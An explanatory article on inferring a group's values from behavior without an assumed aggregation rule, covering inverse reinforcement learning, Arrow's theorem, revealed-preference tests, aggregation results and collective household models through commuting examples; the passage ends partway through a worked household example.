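# Inferring a Group's Values from Its Behavior Without Assuming an Aggregation Rule

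## What group values could mean and what behavior can show

Inferring a group's values from its behavior means working backward from what many people do to what they want. Economists have long done this for single buyers and call it revealed preference. If someone takes the tram when they could have driven, that is evidence that they prefer the tram at those prices and travel times. Computer scientists use a similar method, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), for people who act step by step. IRL infers a reward function, which assigns a number to each thing a person might do in each situation, by assuming that the person acts to collect as much reward as possible, or nearly so. Both fields built most of their theory for one chooser. Groups raise a further problem because "what the group values" can mean several different things.

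Suppose a city's transport office has records of every travel card tap, hourly car counts from the main roads, and ticket and parking prices. On a normal weekday, 60 percent of commuters drive, 30 percent take the tram and 10 percent take the bus. The mayor wants to know what residents value, and a learning system has all of this data to learn from.

Some values are fairly easy to infer. If many drivers pay three euros for a toll road that saves fifteen minutes, the learner can estimate roughly what fifteen minutes is worth, at least to those drivers. But it can't conclude from the 60 percent that residents value driving above the tram. The tram may not reach the suburbs, in which case most drivers never had the option of taking it.

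### Four possible targets

The mayor might be asking about the distribution of individual preferences, such as how many residents would take the tram if it cost the same as driving, or how many would pay two euros to save ten minutes. Answering this doesn't require an aggregation rule, which is a function that turns many people's preferences into one ranking or score for the group. But the distribution can still be hard to infer. If the tram carries half the city every day, perhaps the same half always takes it, or perhaps everyone takes it every other day. A learner can tell these apart with card records, but not with station counts alone.

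Or the mayor might want a single objective that the city acts as if it were maximizing. Economists call the imagined chooser with that objective a representative agent. The learner doesn't need to pick an aggregation rule here either, because the claim is only that one consistent chooser could have produced the city's totals, and economists have a formal test for that. Passing the test wouldn't show that the objective is good for anybody. If traffic jams the same bridge every morning, the totals may look like the choices of someone who prefers to use bridges, even if the jams make everyone worse off.

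A third candidate is a welfare function, which multiplies each resident's utility by a weight and adds up the results. This is an aggregation rule, and somebody has to supply the weights. John Harsanyi gave an argument for this form in 1955, when he showed that respecting unanimous preferences leads to a weighted sum if people rank gambles by expected utility. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) reaches the same form for people who hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one. The form doesn't determine the weights, and in the second setting unanimity can even force the rule to give some people's tastes no weight.

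Finally, the mayor could ask only for the comparisons on which everyone agrees. If every resident prefers a tram every five minutes to a tram every ten at the same fare, the learner can report that without deciding how much weight each resident gets. This requires little more than the principle that unanimous preferences bind the group. Kenneth Arrow, the economist who founded modern social choice theory, thought one could dispute that principle only on a philosophy of "systematically denying people whatever they want". But Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that it can conflict with giving each person a private sphere in which their own preference prevails. A more practical problem is that the residents of a large city agree unanimously on very little.

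### Three voters and a circle

Suppose the learner has somehow recovered every preference perfectly, and that the city has only three residents. They rank three ways to spend the transport budget:

- Ana: road, tram, bus lanes
- Ben: tram, bus lanes, road
- Carla: bus lanes, road, tram

Ana and Carla prefer the road to the tram, Ana and Ben prefer the tram to bus lanes, and Ben and Carla prefer bus lanes to the road. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, a paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. If the council votes first on road against tram and then on the winner against bus lanes, it builds bus lanes. If it starts with tram against bus lanes, it builds the road.

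The learner in this city has the full distribution of preferences and can tell that the residents don't agree unanimously on any pair of options, since every pair splits two to one. But it can't infer the group's favorite from the three rankings.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that with three or more options, no procedure for combining individual rankings, including majority voting, can meet all five of Arrow's requirements. The procedure must accept any combination of individual rankings, and it must always return a group ranking without cycles. If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the group ranking must place it higher. How the group ranks two options must depend only on how individuals rank those two. Finally, no single person's strict preferences may always prevail.

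A learner studying one city's commuting faces only one set of preferences, but its designer fixes the method before the data come in. The method therefore has to cope with whatever residents turn out to want, which is roughly the reason Arrow gave for considering more than one set of preferences. The economist Ian Little objected in 1952 that when tastes change, nothing requires the new group ranking to resemble the old one in any particular way, and others took this to favor working with people's actual preferences alone. That doesn't help the designer much, because the designer has to choose a method before knowing those preferences. The designer has more freedom if some preferences can be ruled out in advance.

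Another way out is to use more information than rankings. If Ana cares about the road ten times as much as Ben minds it, a rule that adds up strengths of preference can pick a winner. Arrow doubted that adding one person's utility to another's makes sense, and commuting data give his doubt some support. A toll payment shows how one driver trades euros against minutes, but toll records don't show how one driver's gain compares with another's. A rich driver may pay more than a poor one to save the same fifteen minutes because three euros matter less to the rich driver.

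### Rules that nobody chose

Letting the residents' behavior do the combining may not avoid these problems, because that process can itself be an aggregation rule. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, define such a rule as any function from individual inputs to a collective output, and they count informal mechanisms as well as ballots. They call the informal ones "implicit voting", or voting with one's feet, and their example is a group of animals deciding together where to go. Commuters who fill a tram line until the city extends it are arguably voting in the same sense.

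Which rule such a process follows can depend on details that no participant thinks about. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (Vojnović, 2026) mathematically analyzes agents that repeatedly revise their behavior toward what they prefer while staying close to what the agents around them do. In one example, one agent prefers option A to option B by 6 points to 0, and two others prefer B by 1 point to 0. Each agent's influence depends on who watches whom. The first agent's influence is one quarter, and each of the others has three eighths.

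If the agents judge options against a fixed outside standard, the strength of their preferences counts, so A gets 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, B gets 0.75 × 1 = 0.75, and all three agents end up at A. If they judge each option by how often it beats what the others are currently doing, a strong preference counts for no more than a sure win. The first agent adds 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 in A's favor, the other two add 0.75 × 0.23 ≈ 0.17 in B's, and all three end up at B.

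The preferences and the influence are the same in both runs. The agents are idealized (Vojnović has in mind AI models, each trained on its own preference data), so the result isn't evidence about commuters. It does show that a learner can watch a group reach complete agreement and still not know whether the agreement reflects how strongly people want something, how many want it, or the influence of widely watched people. Something similar can happen inside the learner, because fitting one reward to many people's comparisons can amount to a Borda count, which scores each option by how often it wins on average.

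### Too little data, or the wrong kind

A learner can fail because it has too little data or because it has a kind of data that could never be enough, and these two problems are easy to confuse. One rainy week of tram counts is a poor guide to a normal week, but a year of counts fixes that. Even ten years of station counts can't distinguish a city where half the people always take the tram from one where everybody takes it half the time.

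Economists say that a quantity is identified if unlimited data would determine it under the stated assumptions. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, traces the term to Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1949 proposed supposing that the exact probabilities behind the data are known and asking what is still undetermined. Manski writes that more of the same data can't solve an identification problem. One has to add assumptions or collect a different kind of data, as the city does when it adds card records to its station counts.

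The data and assumptions leave open a feasible set, which contains all the preferences or reward functions that fit the data equally well under those assumptions. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), which formally stated the IRL problem, begins by describing such a set, made up of every reward function under which a given behavior is optimal.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress that inferring reward from behavior requires a model of how the two relate. They also stress that the usual models, in which people choose the best option with some random error, are much simpler than the way people actually choose.

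A learner that observes several people can intersect their feasible sets. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) do this in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* for demonstrators (the people whose behavior the learner observes) who all pursue the same reward imperfectly. For each demonstrator, they keep the rewards under which that person comes within a stated amount of the best possible result. Adding a person can shrink the common set but never enlarge it. But a reward that is the same everywhere always remains in the set, because every way of behaving is optimal under it.

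That surviving reward is a nuisance when everyone shares a single reward, and a worse problem for a group. Suppose two commuters have opposite tastes and the method assumes both act optimally. The intersection of the rewards consistent with each commuter's behavior still contains rewards that are indifferent between their choices, so it isn't empty and we get no warning that their tastes conflict.

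### Why one person's reward is never unique

Even one person who makes no mistakes, observed forever, leaves the reward open. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that this holds under perfect information about optimal behavior. The best-known reason is a result that Ng and colleagues proved in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Attach any number Φ(s), a "potential", to each situation s. Then change the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a as follows:

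R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that sets how much the next step's reward counts compared with this step's. The two rewards always make the same behavior optimal.

Suppose a commuter holds either a parking permit or a tram pass, and each month keeps it or swaps it for the other. The two states are car and tram. We set γ = 0.5, which makes the commuter unrealistically impatient but keeps the arithmetic short, and we set Φ(car) = −6 and Φ(tram) = 0.

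| What the commuter does this month | First reward | Potential term | Second reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the parking permit | 1 | +3 | 4 |
| Swaps the permit for a tram pass | 0 | +6 | 6 |
| Keeps the tram pass | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Swaps the pass for a permit | 0 | −3 | −3 |

For someone who starts with the permit, swapping at once and then keeping the pass is worth 0 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 3 under the first reward, and keeping the permit forever is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Under the second reward, the plans are worth 9 and 8. Swapping is worth 1 more under both rewards, and someone who already has the pass keeps it under both. The potential terms cancel from one month to the next, leaving only −Φ(starting state), so the values of all plans from the same starting state change by the same amount.

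Under the first reward, a month on the tram is worth three times a month of driving. Under the second, a month of driving is worth more than a month on the tram (4 against 3), but the commuter gives it up for a one-time gain from switching. No record of the commuter's behavior can show which reward is correct.

Whether the difference between the two rewards matters depends on how they are used, according to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022). If the learner only wants to compute the best behavior in the same environment, either reward will do. If the environment changes, there may be no such guarantee. Suppose the city abolishes swaps and permanently assigns each household a permit or a pass. The commuter is better off with the pass under the first reward (6 to 2), but with the permit under the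 second (8 to 6). The commuter's behavior can't show which reward is right about this, because the commuter never got to choose the starting point, which is what the planner is now choosing.

The problem remains when choices are noisy. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, shows that a standard economists' model of repeated choice and a standard form of IRL are the same model. In this model, people choose better actions more often but don't always choose the best, and the potential term leaves every choice probability unchanged. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to more general settings and adds that the reward can also vary freely on events that never occur. For example, commuting records don't constrain estimates of how much residents would benefit from a night tram that doesn't run.

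Economists usually handle this by assuming a fixed reward for one action in every state. If the learner assumes that swapping is worth zero in both directions, and choices follow the noisy model, it recovers the first column of the table. Kang calls this assumption a normalization. It is harmless for predicting choices in the same city, but it is a substantive claim about what the commuter values, and the learner can't check it against the travel records.

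### Strategy, imitation and error

So far the commuter has acted alone and known the options. Group behavior differs from this in three ways, each of which can lead a learner to infer a value that nobody holds.

People respond to one another strategically. A driver who would rather sleep until eight may leave home at six because the bridge is crowded at seven. A learner that ignores the traffic will wrongly infer that the driver likes early mornings. The commuters are in equilibrium when none of them would gain by changing only their own action.

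People's choices are also influenced by the choices they see others make, which is called peer influence. For example, a new employee takes the bus because the colleagues at the next desks take it, and never looks up the tram. Each day's bus count then includes one more rider, who may have no preference for buses.

People also make mistakes. Someone might drive the ring road to work believing it is the fastest route, although a tram line that opened last spring would save ten minutes. To correct for such mistakes, the learner needs an error model, which is an assumption about how choices depart from what the chooser values. The learner can't get this model from the choices alone, because this driver's records look just like those of someone who knows about the tram and gladly gives up ten minutes to drive.

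## Testing whether a group acts as if it had one set of preferences

A driver who never noticed the new tram line still leaves travel records that are consistent with some set of preferences. Economists can use prices and quantities alone to identify records that no preferences could explain. The same method works on one shopper's receipts and on a city's totals, where it shows whether a representative agent, a single consumer with one set of preferences, could have produced them.

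The test has five steps:

1. For each period, list the prices and what the buyer bought. Call the purchases a basket.
2. Work out what each basket would have cost at every other period's prices.
3. If the buyer chose basket A when basket B would have cost no more, record that A is directly revealed preferred to B. If B would have cost less, the preference is strict, because the buyer could have had B and kept some money.
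4. Join these comparisons into chains. If A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C.
5. Look for a contradiction, which is a chain leading from A to B when the buyer also chose B at a time when A was strictly cheaper.

Records without such a contradiction satisfy the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that records satisfy GARP if and only if there is a continuous, concave utility function, in which more of any good is better, that makes every chosen basket at least as good as anything else the buyer could afford (as stated in Seror 2026, *Measuring Hidden Consumer Heterogeneity with Revealed Preferences*). Many such functions usually fit the same records, so when the records pass the test, the learner is left with a set of possible utility functions.

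The theorem has a second form, which Cherchye, Crawford and colleagues (2013), in *Gorman revisited*, use to study groups. Records pass if we can find a utility level u and a positive number β for each period, such that for every pair of periods s and t:

uₛ ≤ uₜ + βₜ × (cost of basket s at period t's prices − spending in period t)

Here βₜ is the extra utility that one more euro would have brought in period t. The inequality means that basket s can't be better than basket t by more than the utility that the extra money it cost would have brought. Standard linear programming can check whether such numbers exist.

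A group can sometimes pass this test whatever it buys. If a city's income grows faster than prices every year, residents can always afford last year's basket and could never have afforded this year's basket a year earlier, so their purchases cannot contradict each other. The test can find a contradiction only when prices move enough that budgets cross.

### Two consistent buyers and an inconsistent total

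Dora and Emil each spend 10 euros a week on tram rides and hours of parking.

| Prices | Dora buys | Emil buys | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1: ride 2 euros, hour 1 euro | 5 rides, 0 hours | 3 rides, 4 hours | 8 rides, 4 hours |
| Week 2: ride 1 euro, hour 2 euros | 4 rides, 3 hours | 0 rides, 5 hours | 4 rides, 8 hours |

In week 2, Dora could have bought her week 1 basket for 5 euros, so she prefers the week 2 basket. Her choices are consistent because the week 2 basket would have cost 11 euros in week 1, more than she had. Emil's choices are also consistent, because he prefers his week 1 basket and couldn't have afforded it in week 2.

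Together, the pair spends 20 euros a week. At week 1 prices, their combined week 2 purchases would have cost 4 × 2 + 8 × 1 = 16 euros. At week 2 prices, their combined week 1 purchases would have cost 8 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 16 euros. So in each week, the pair could have bought the other week's goods and kept 4 euros. No single chooser who prefers more to less would make both choices.

Neither Dora nor Emil made a mistake or changed preferences. When the tram gets cheaper, Dora is much better off and spends the gain on parking. When parking gets more expensive, Emil is worse off and gives up the tram to keep his parking. A learner that fitted one reward function plus random error to the totals would wrongly attribute the contradiction to error.

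Opposite tastes can also produce consistent totals. Suppose one resident spends all 10 euros on the tram each week and another spends all 10 on parking. Their totals are 5 rides and 10 hours in week 1, and 10 rides and 5 hours in week 2. Each total would have cost 25 euros at the other week's prices, more than their combined budget of 20, so the totals pass. They look like the choices of someone who always splits a budget evenly between tram and parking, which neither resident does.

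### How little individual consistency implies about totals

Dora and Emil aren't a freak case. In the early 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that adding up consistent people can produce almost any pattern. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, explains the result for an economy where people start with some goods and trade them. A person's excess demand is what they want at the going prices minus what they already own. If everyone has textbook preferences, the economy's total excess demand has three properties:

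- It changes without jumps as prices change.
- Its total value is always zero, because people pay for what they buy with what they sell.
- It stays the same if all prices double.

Debreu's theorem states the converse: for any function with these three properties, some collection of ordinary consumers has exactly that total excess demand at all prices above a small minimum. No other property of individual behavior, including consistency, has to carry over to the total.

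Alan Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch showed in 1986 that this still holds when everyone has identical preferences and almost the same income, and that only exactly equal incomes rule it out.

In these models, people sell what they own, so a price change also changes their incomes. Commuters' incomes mostly don't depend on tram fares, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly, but a related result does. According to *Beyond the Mean* (Maes and Malhotra, 2024), Pierre-André Chiappori and Ivar Ekeland showed in 1999 that smooth market demand can, near any given prices, be split among finitely many consistent buyers if it meets two basic accounting conditions. Kenneth Arrow had concluded in 1990 that "in the aggregate, the hypothesis of rational behaviour has, in general, no implications".

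We also can't infer individuals' preferences from the group's totals. Kirman describes an example by Jean-Michel Grandmont in which widely dispersed behavior makes total demand regular, even if individuals do nothing more rational than stay within their budgets. So a city's totals may pass the test because its residents behave so differently from one another, and we may learn little about what any of them wants.

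### When it doesn't matter who has the money

In 1953, Terence Gorman identified the condition under which a group's total demand depends only on prices and total income, not on how that income is distributed. At any given prices, everyone must spend an extra euro in the same way. This means that for each good, people's Engel curves, which plot purchases against income, must be straight and parallel. If Dora and Emil would both spend 60 cents of an extra euro on tram rides, then moving a euro from one to the other leaves their total spending on tram rides unchanged.

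People may still differ under this condition, but only in a limited way. Each person's utility at the best affordable basket must have the form

(income − a) / b

where a and b both depend on prices. The number a can differ from person to person, and b has to be the same for everyone. This means that an extra euro brings everyone the same utility, 1/b. Economists call the resulting agreement between individual and total demand exact aggregation. It gives a representative agent whose preferences can also serve as a welfare function, which is much more than the test on totals can establish.

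Cherchye and colleagues turned Gorman's condition into a test on purchase records. They proved that, as long as prices don't all change in the same proportion, the test is whether each person's purchases satisfy Afriat's inequalities using the same β for everyone in a given period. Dora and Emil fail this test. Dora's inequalities, u₁ ≤ u₂ − 5β₂ and u₂ ≤ u₁ + β₁, together require β₁ to be at least 5β₂, and Emil's require β₂ to be at least 5β₁. Either requirement can be met alone, but no positive β₁ and β₂ meet both.

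The researchers applied the test to a quarterly survey of Spanish households. They chose 342 couples in which the husband worked full time and the wife was outside the labor force, so that decisions about work would interfere less with decisions about shopping. They used five observations of each couple's purchases across 15 groups of nondurable goods, such as food, petrol and restaurant meals. When tested separately, 326 of the 342 households passed, but those 326 as a group failed the test for exact aggregation.

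Cherchye and colleagues then sorted the consistent households into 52 groups by characteristics such as age, schooling, household size and number of children. All 34 groups with more than one household failed the test, including groups of just two. Finally, they used an algorithm to divide the households into as few groups as possible while meeting the condition within each group. This required between 90 and 103 groups. The largest group the algorithm could build had 19 households, and the average had fewer than four.

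The failures are more informative than the passes. Five observations give a household few chances to contradict itself, so the 95 percent pass rate is only weak evidence that households are consistent. The group test is also lenient. The residents who buy only tram rides or only parking violate Gorman's condition, since they spend an extra euro on different things, yet their two weeks of records pass with β = 1 throughout. Because such a lenient test rejects even pairs of similar households, a city's residents seem unlikely to satisfy the condition. The Spanish totals could still satisfy GARP, because exact aggregation is a much stronger requirement.

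A group could also be unified in the sense that all its members share one utility function. Seror tested for this using the grocery purchases of 480 American households over 26 months. The procedure draws one month at random for each household, sorts the households into groups whose combined purchases fit a single utility function, and repeats this 500 times. On average, the purchases of two households taken alone fit a single utility function 99 percent of the time, but the two households were placed in the same group only 37 percent of the time.

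Some of that gap comes from the method. In a simulation, people with identical tastes showed a gap of 44 percentage points, compared with 62 for the real households. So the data suggest that a learner comparing people two at a time would overestimate how alike they are, but the data don't show that most households disagree.

### What more data brings back

The results of Sonnenschein, Mantel and Debreu apply when an observer sees only totals. Brown and Matzkin (1996), in *Testable Restrictions on the Equilibrium Manifold*, asked what changes when the observer also knows each person's income, but not what each person bought. They wrote down the inequalities that prices, incomes and total supplies must satisfy if they come from an economy of consistent traders in equilibrium. Then they used an algebraic method called quantifier elimination to remove unobservable quantities, such as utility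 levels. This leaves a set of conditions that real data can violate.

The totals from Dora and Emil's two weeks show why it helps to know each resident's income. Suppose the learner sees only that the two residents together bought 8 rides and 4 hours in week 1, and 4 rides and 8 hours in week 2, at the same prices as before. If each resident had 10 euros a week, both could be consistent, as Dora and Emil are. If one had 19 euros and the other had 1, the richer resident would have to be inconsistent. Whatever this resident bought in week 1 was part of that week's total, so it would have cost at most 16 euros at week 2 prices. The week 2 purchases would also have cost at most 16 euros at week 1 prices. Since the richer resident spent 19 euros each week, this person chose each basket when the other was cheaper, however the purchases were divided between the two residents.

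Maes and Malhotra get restrictions without any individual records. They use the spread of purchases as well as the average. For two goods, the argument takes a few lines. Let q be how much of a good someone buys, p its price and y the person's income. If the price rises and the person gets just enough extra money to afford the old basket, a consistent person won't buy more of the good:

∂q/∂p + q × ∂q/∂y ≤ 0

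Averaging the first term over people gives the effect of price on average demand. The second term is harder, because the average of a product isn't the product of the averages. But q × ∂q/∂y is half of the rate at which q² changes with income, and the average of q² depends only on the mean and variance of purchases. Writing M for the mean and V for the variance among people who face the same prices and have the same income, we get:

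∂M/∂p + M × ∂M/∂y + ½ × ∂V/∂y ≤ 0

The first two terms are the test we would apply to an imaginary average resident, and the last term corrects for differences between real residents. If heavy tram users ride less as they get richer and light users ride more, the variance in ridership falls with income. The average resident can then look inconsistent even though every real resident is consistent.

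The city would again need card records, not just station counts, and rough data on riders' incomes. The method also assumes that tastes are unrelated to prices and incomes. This assumption could easily fail if people who like trams choose to live where fares are low.

Adding higher moments, which further describe the shape of the distribution, makes the test stricter. With two goods, the full set of moments captures everything that consistency implies, but with more goods it misses some inconsistencies, including some cycles through three or more baskets. Random utility tests use the whole distribution of choices instead.

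In a simulated population, Maes and Malhotra's test with three moments detected a problem only when more than 40 to 50 percent of consumers were inconsistent, so a city could pass even if a third of its residents chose inconsistently. These tests check whether individuals are consistent, so even a clear pass wouldn't mean that the group has one set of preferences.

### A representative who disagrees with everyone

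Even if the totals pass and the learner finds an objective that fits them perfectly, the mayor could go wrong by using it to choose between policies. Gorman warned in 1976 that such a representative may be "radiantly happy when those he represents are miserable". *Aggregation without the aggravation?* (Cherchye, Crawford and colleagues, 2012), an earlier version of the Spanish study, quotes his remark.

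Two other residents, Finn and Greta, show how this can happen.

| Prices | Finn buys | Greta buys | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| March: ride 1 euro, hour 2 euros | 4 rides, 1 hour | 4 rides, 1 hour | 8 rides, 2 hours |
| April: ride 2 euros, hour 1 euro | 2 rides, 4 hours | 2 rides, 4 hours | 4 rides, 8 hours |
| May: ride 1 euro, hour 1 euro | 0 rides, 4 hours | 4 rides, 3 hours | 4 rides, 7 hours |

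In April the pair spent 16 euros, and the May total would have cost 15, so the representative prefers April's total to May's. In May they spent 11 euros, and the March total would have cost 10, so the representative prefers May's total to March's. No comparison contradicts this ranking, so the totals pass the test, and every representative that fits them prefers April's total to March's.

Finn and Greta may both prefer March. Neither could afford their April basket in March, or their March basket in April, so their choices don't show which month they prefer. If r is rides and h is hours, all of Greta's purchases are optimal for someone whose utility is the smallest of r + 2h − 1, 2r + h − 4 and r + h. Finn's are optimal if we replace r + h with 5r + 5h − 20. Both functions give March a utility of 5 and April a utility of 4.

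The trouble comes from May, when Greta had 7 euros to spend and Finn had only 4. In the totals, April beats May because Finn was much better off in April, and May beats March because Greta was much better off in May. Chaining the two comparisons combines Finn's gain with Greta's and ranks April above March, which neither of them does.

This example relies on income shifting between people, but the problem can arise without it. Kirman credits the first numerical example to Michael Jerison, who in 1984 kept each person's share of total income fixed and still found a representative that ranked two situations in the opposite order from both people it represented. Maes and Malhotra note that James Dow and Sérgio Werlang studied the same failure in 1988. A representative can therefore fit the data and still violate unanimous agreement, the least controversial of the mayor's possible targets.

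Maes and Malhotra offer a partial safeguard. In their framework, a representative tracks average welfare exactly when the variance of demand, and the covariance between goods, don't change with income, which makes the correction term in their inequality disappear. This condition is weaker than Gorman's, and a learner with data on individual purchases and incomes can check it. But it concerns average welfare, so it doesn't establish whether the average is the right thing to care about.

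A representative can also stop fitting as soon as the city bases a policy on it. Kirman's example is rules that limit how much investors may borrow to buy shares. Paul Kupiec and Steven Sharpe modeled a market in which these rules constrain only some investors. A representative that matched the market before the rules changed no longer matched it afterward, so it gave the wrong prediction. Free tram passes for pensioners would raise the same problem because they would change only some residents' choices.

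### Why representative agents rarely exist

Many economic models assume that a single representative chooser fits the group's totals and also has the same kind of preferences as everyone else, with some typical level of patience or caution. Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, examined when this is possible. For private consumption, they required that a weighted average of people's utilities always equal the representative's utility from the weighted average of their consumption. They proved that this works only if utility is linear in consumption and differences between people only add a constant. Almost no applied model assumes such linearity, which implies that an extra euro's worth of consumption matters as much to someone with nothing as to someone with plenty.

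The problem remains even when everyone shares the same outcome. Suppose two residents benefit equally from a public budget of size x, and each has a constant degree of risk aversion, 0.2 for one and 0.8 for the other. If we add their utilities with equal weights, the group's risk aversion changes with the size of the budget. Jackson and Yariv's formula puts it at about 0.76 when x is 0.01, 0.5 when x is 1 and 0.24 when x is 100.

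Averaging can also make a group seem to become more patient as it looks further ahead, even though no member does. Suppose one person values each year at half of the year before, and another values it at nine tenths. On average, they value next year at 0.7 of this year and the year after at 0.53, which is about 0.76 of next year's value. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) usually assumes one fixed discount factor, which cannot represent this pattern.

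Jackson and Yariv's requirement is demanding, and a learner may not need a representative of the same type as the residents. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev (2024), in *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation*, let the representative change with the distribution of income. A representative then always exists if each person divides their spending in the same proportions at every income level. Its preferences are a kind of income-weighted average of individual preferences.

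The two residents, one who buys only tram rides and one who buys only parking, fit this case. If their incomes are equal, their representative spends half its budget on the tram. If the tram rider has 15 euros and the other resident has 5, the representative spends three quarters of its budget on the tram. The market in effect weights the residents' preferences by income instead of equally, and a learner that reports the representative's tastes as the city's values implicitly adopts that aggregation rule.

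Even then, the representative's gains and losses can differ from the group's. When the tram fare falls from 2 euros to 1 and parking rises from 1 to 2, a representative who splits spending evenly is as well off as before. But at the old prices, the tram rider would have needed 10 more euros to be as well off as at the new ones, and the parker would have needed 5 fewer, for a net gain of 5 euros. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev show in general that, among all the populations that could have produced the same totals, the representative's utility gives the lowest estimate of the gains.

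Real purchases add another difficulty, because most people buy none of most things. Someone who never takes the tram can't take it less when the fare rises, so the total response depends on who is still riding. Rodrigues (2026), in *Consumer Choice over Shopping Baskets*, works out when a group can still be treated as one representative consumer in a model with linear demand, and applies the model to almost 30,000 supermarket products in Portugal. Consumers must roughly agree on which goods can replace which, though they may differ in many other ways, and the data must contain a rich enough mix of shopping baskets. Agreement about substitutes is perhaps plausible for brands of milk. It is less plausible for commuters, since the tram can replace the car for someone who lives beside a stop but not for someone in a suburb without one.

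A household that divides its money to maximize a welfare function behaves like a single chooser under mild conditions, as Paul Samuelson argued in 1956. But that welfare function is an assumed aggregation rule. Researchers can avoid choosing the rule in advance by assuming only that the household is efficient, meaning that nobody in it could gain without someone else losing.

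## Recovering members' preferences and weights by assuming only efficiency

Suppose a couple, Hana and Ivo, share one bank account, and the learner sees only what they buy with it. They may bargain over every purchase, take turns, or let whoever cares more decide. A collective model assumes only that, however they decide, the outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning that neither could gain without the other losing. Pierre-André Chiappori introduced these models in 1988, and they are the closest econometrics has come to inferring a group's values without assuming an aggregation rule.

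If each person's utility is concave, every efficient outcome solves a problem of this form:

maximize μ₁(p, y) × U₁ + μ₂(p, y) × U₂, while spending at most y

Here p is prices, y is the couple's joint income, and μ₁ and μ₂ are weights that add up to 1. This looks like a welfare function, except that the weights are unknowns the learner tries to infer. They can change with prices and income. If Hana's wage rises, for example, she may get more say.

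Chiappori and Ekeland (2011), in *New Developments in Aggregation Economics*, interpret the weights as a measure of power but warn that they depend on how we scale each member's utility. We could double all of Hana's utility numbers and halve her weight without changing any purchase, so a weight of 0.6 against 0.4 doesn't show who has more power. But once we fix the utility scales, raising Hana's weight relative to Ivo's moves the outcome in her favor.

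### How inconsistent an efficient group can look

If the weights never changed, the couple would behave like the household in Samuelson's argument, and its totals would pass the test for a single consistent chooser. Dora and Emil's totals failed that test, although neither could have gained without the other losing. Their weights must therefore have shifted when prices changed between the two weeks.

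Chiappori and Ekeland (2005), in *Characterizing Group Behavior*, worked out how far an efficient group can depart from the behavior of one person. Their result concerns the Slutsky matrix, a table of how purchases of each good respond to the price of every good when the buyer gets just enough extra income to afford the old basket. For one consistent buyer, the table is symmetric. A one-cent rise in the tram fare changes hours of parking by as much as a one-cent rise in the parking price changes tram rides. For an efficient group of S people, the table has two parts:

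group's table = a table that one consistent buyer could have + a table of rank at most S − 1

The rank of a table is the number of independent patterns in it. A price change alters what a couple can afford, which alone would keep the table symmetric, but it may also shift weight from one partner to the other. Weight can move between two people along only one line, so a couple's departure from symmetry has rank at most one. With three people, the rank can be as high as two. Chiappori and Ekeland summarize this as "how you consume is how many you are". They also prove a converse, that any smooth demand function that meets the condition near some set of prices could have come from an efficient group of that size.

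Several studies have tested the condition on household spending. According to the 2011 review, they strongly reject symmetry for families with several members but not for single people, and they don't reject the weaker condition for couples.

The condition is useless for a city because it rules nothing out once the group has at least as many members as there are goods. If each good is for private use, for example, a learner can assign all the tram rides to one imaginary resident, all the parking to another, and so on. Someone who consumes only one good can't make contradictory choices, so every record satisfies the condition. The learner could instead treat the city as a few blocs, but each bloc would then have to act like one consumer. Even pairs of similar Spanish households failed a strict version of that requirement.

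### Why totals don't reveal who wants what

Even for a couple, efficiency alone doesn't identify the members' preferences. Suppose Hana and Ivo share everything they buy, and their utilities are U₁ and U₂. Now imagine another couple with these utilities:

V₁ = U₁ − 0.1 × U₂ and V₂ = U₂ − 0.1 × U₁

Rearranging gives U₁ = (V₁ + 0.1 × V₂) / 0.99, and similarly for U₂. Any weighted sum of the first couple's utilities is therefore also a weighted sum of the second couple's, with different positive weights, so the two couples buy the same things. We could subtract 0.05 or 0.07 instead of 0.1, as long as both partners still prefer more of every good. *The Micro Economics of Group Behavior* (Chiappori and Ekeland, 2005) uses this construction to show that infinitely many combinations of preferences and weights fit the same totals.

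The difference matters to the people involved. A change that raises U₁ by 1 and U₂ by 20 benefits both members of the first couple, but in the second couple it lowers V₁ by 1, so the first member is worse off.

If the learner knows that Hana gets nothing from Ivo's parking permit, it can rule out the second couple, because V₁ contains a piece of Ivo's utility and would make Hana care about the permit. Chiappori and Ekeland (2009) prove in *The Microeconomics of Efficient Group Behavior* that if, for each member, there is at least one good that member doesn't consume, total demand generally identifies everything needed to determine who gains from a policy. The exceptions are special cases that a small change in the model would remove.

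Some ambiguity remains when partners consume goods separately. The learner might attribute ten euros more of food to Ivo and ten euros less to Hana, then adjust their estimated tastes so that both are as well off as before. This doesn't matter for policy, because the same people gain and lose in every version.

### Recovering two people from one account

A simplified version of the model in Chiappori and Ekeland's *Supplement to "The Micro Economics of Efficient Group Behavior"* (2009) shows how the recovery works. In a couple, Hana never parks and Ivo never takes the tram. Their utilities are logarithmic, so each person divides their share of the couple's spending among goods in fixed proportions, and that share equals their weight. The learner sees only how the couple's total spending is divided among goods at two levels of income, with prices unchanged.

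| Joint monthly income | Tram | Parking | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 euros | 8% | 30% | 62% |
| 2,000 euros | 10% | 25% | 65% |

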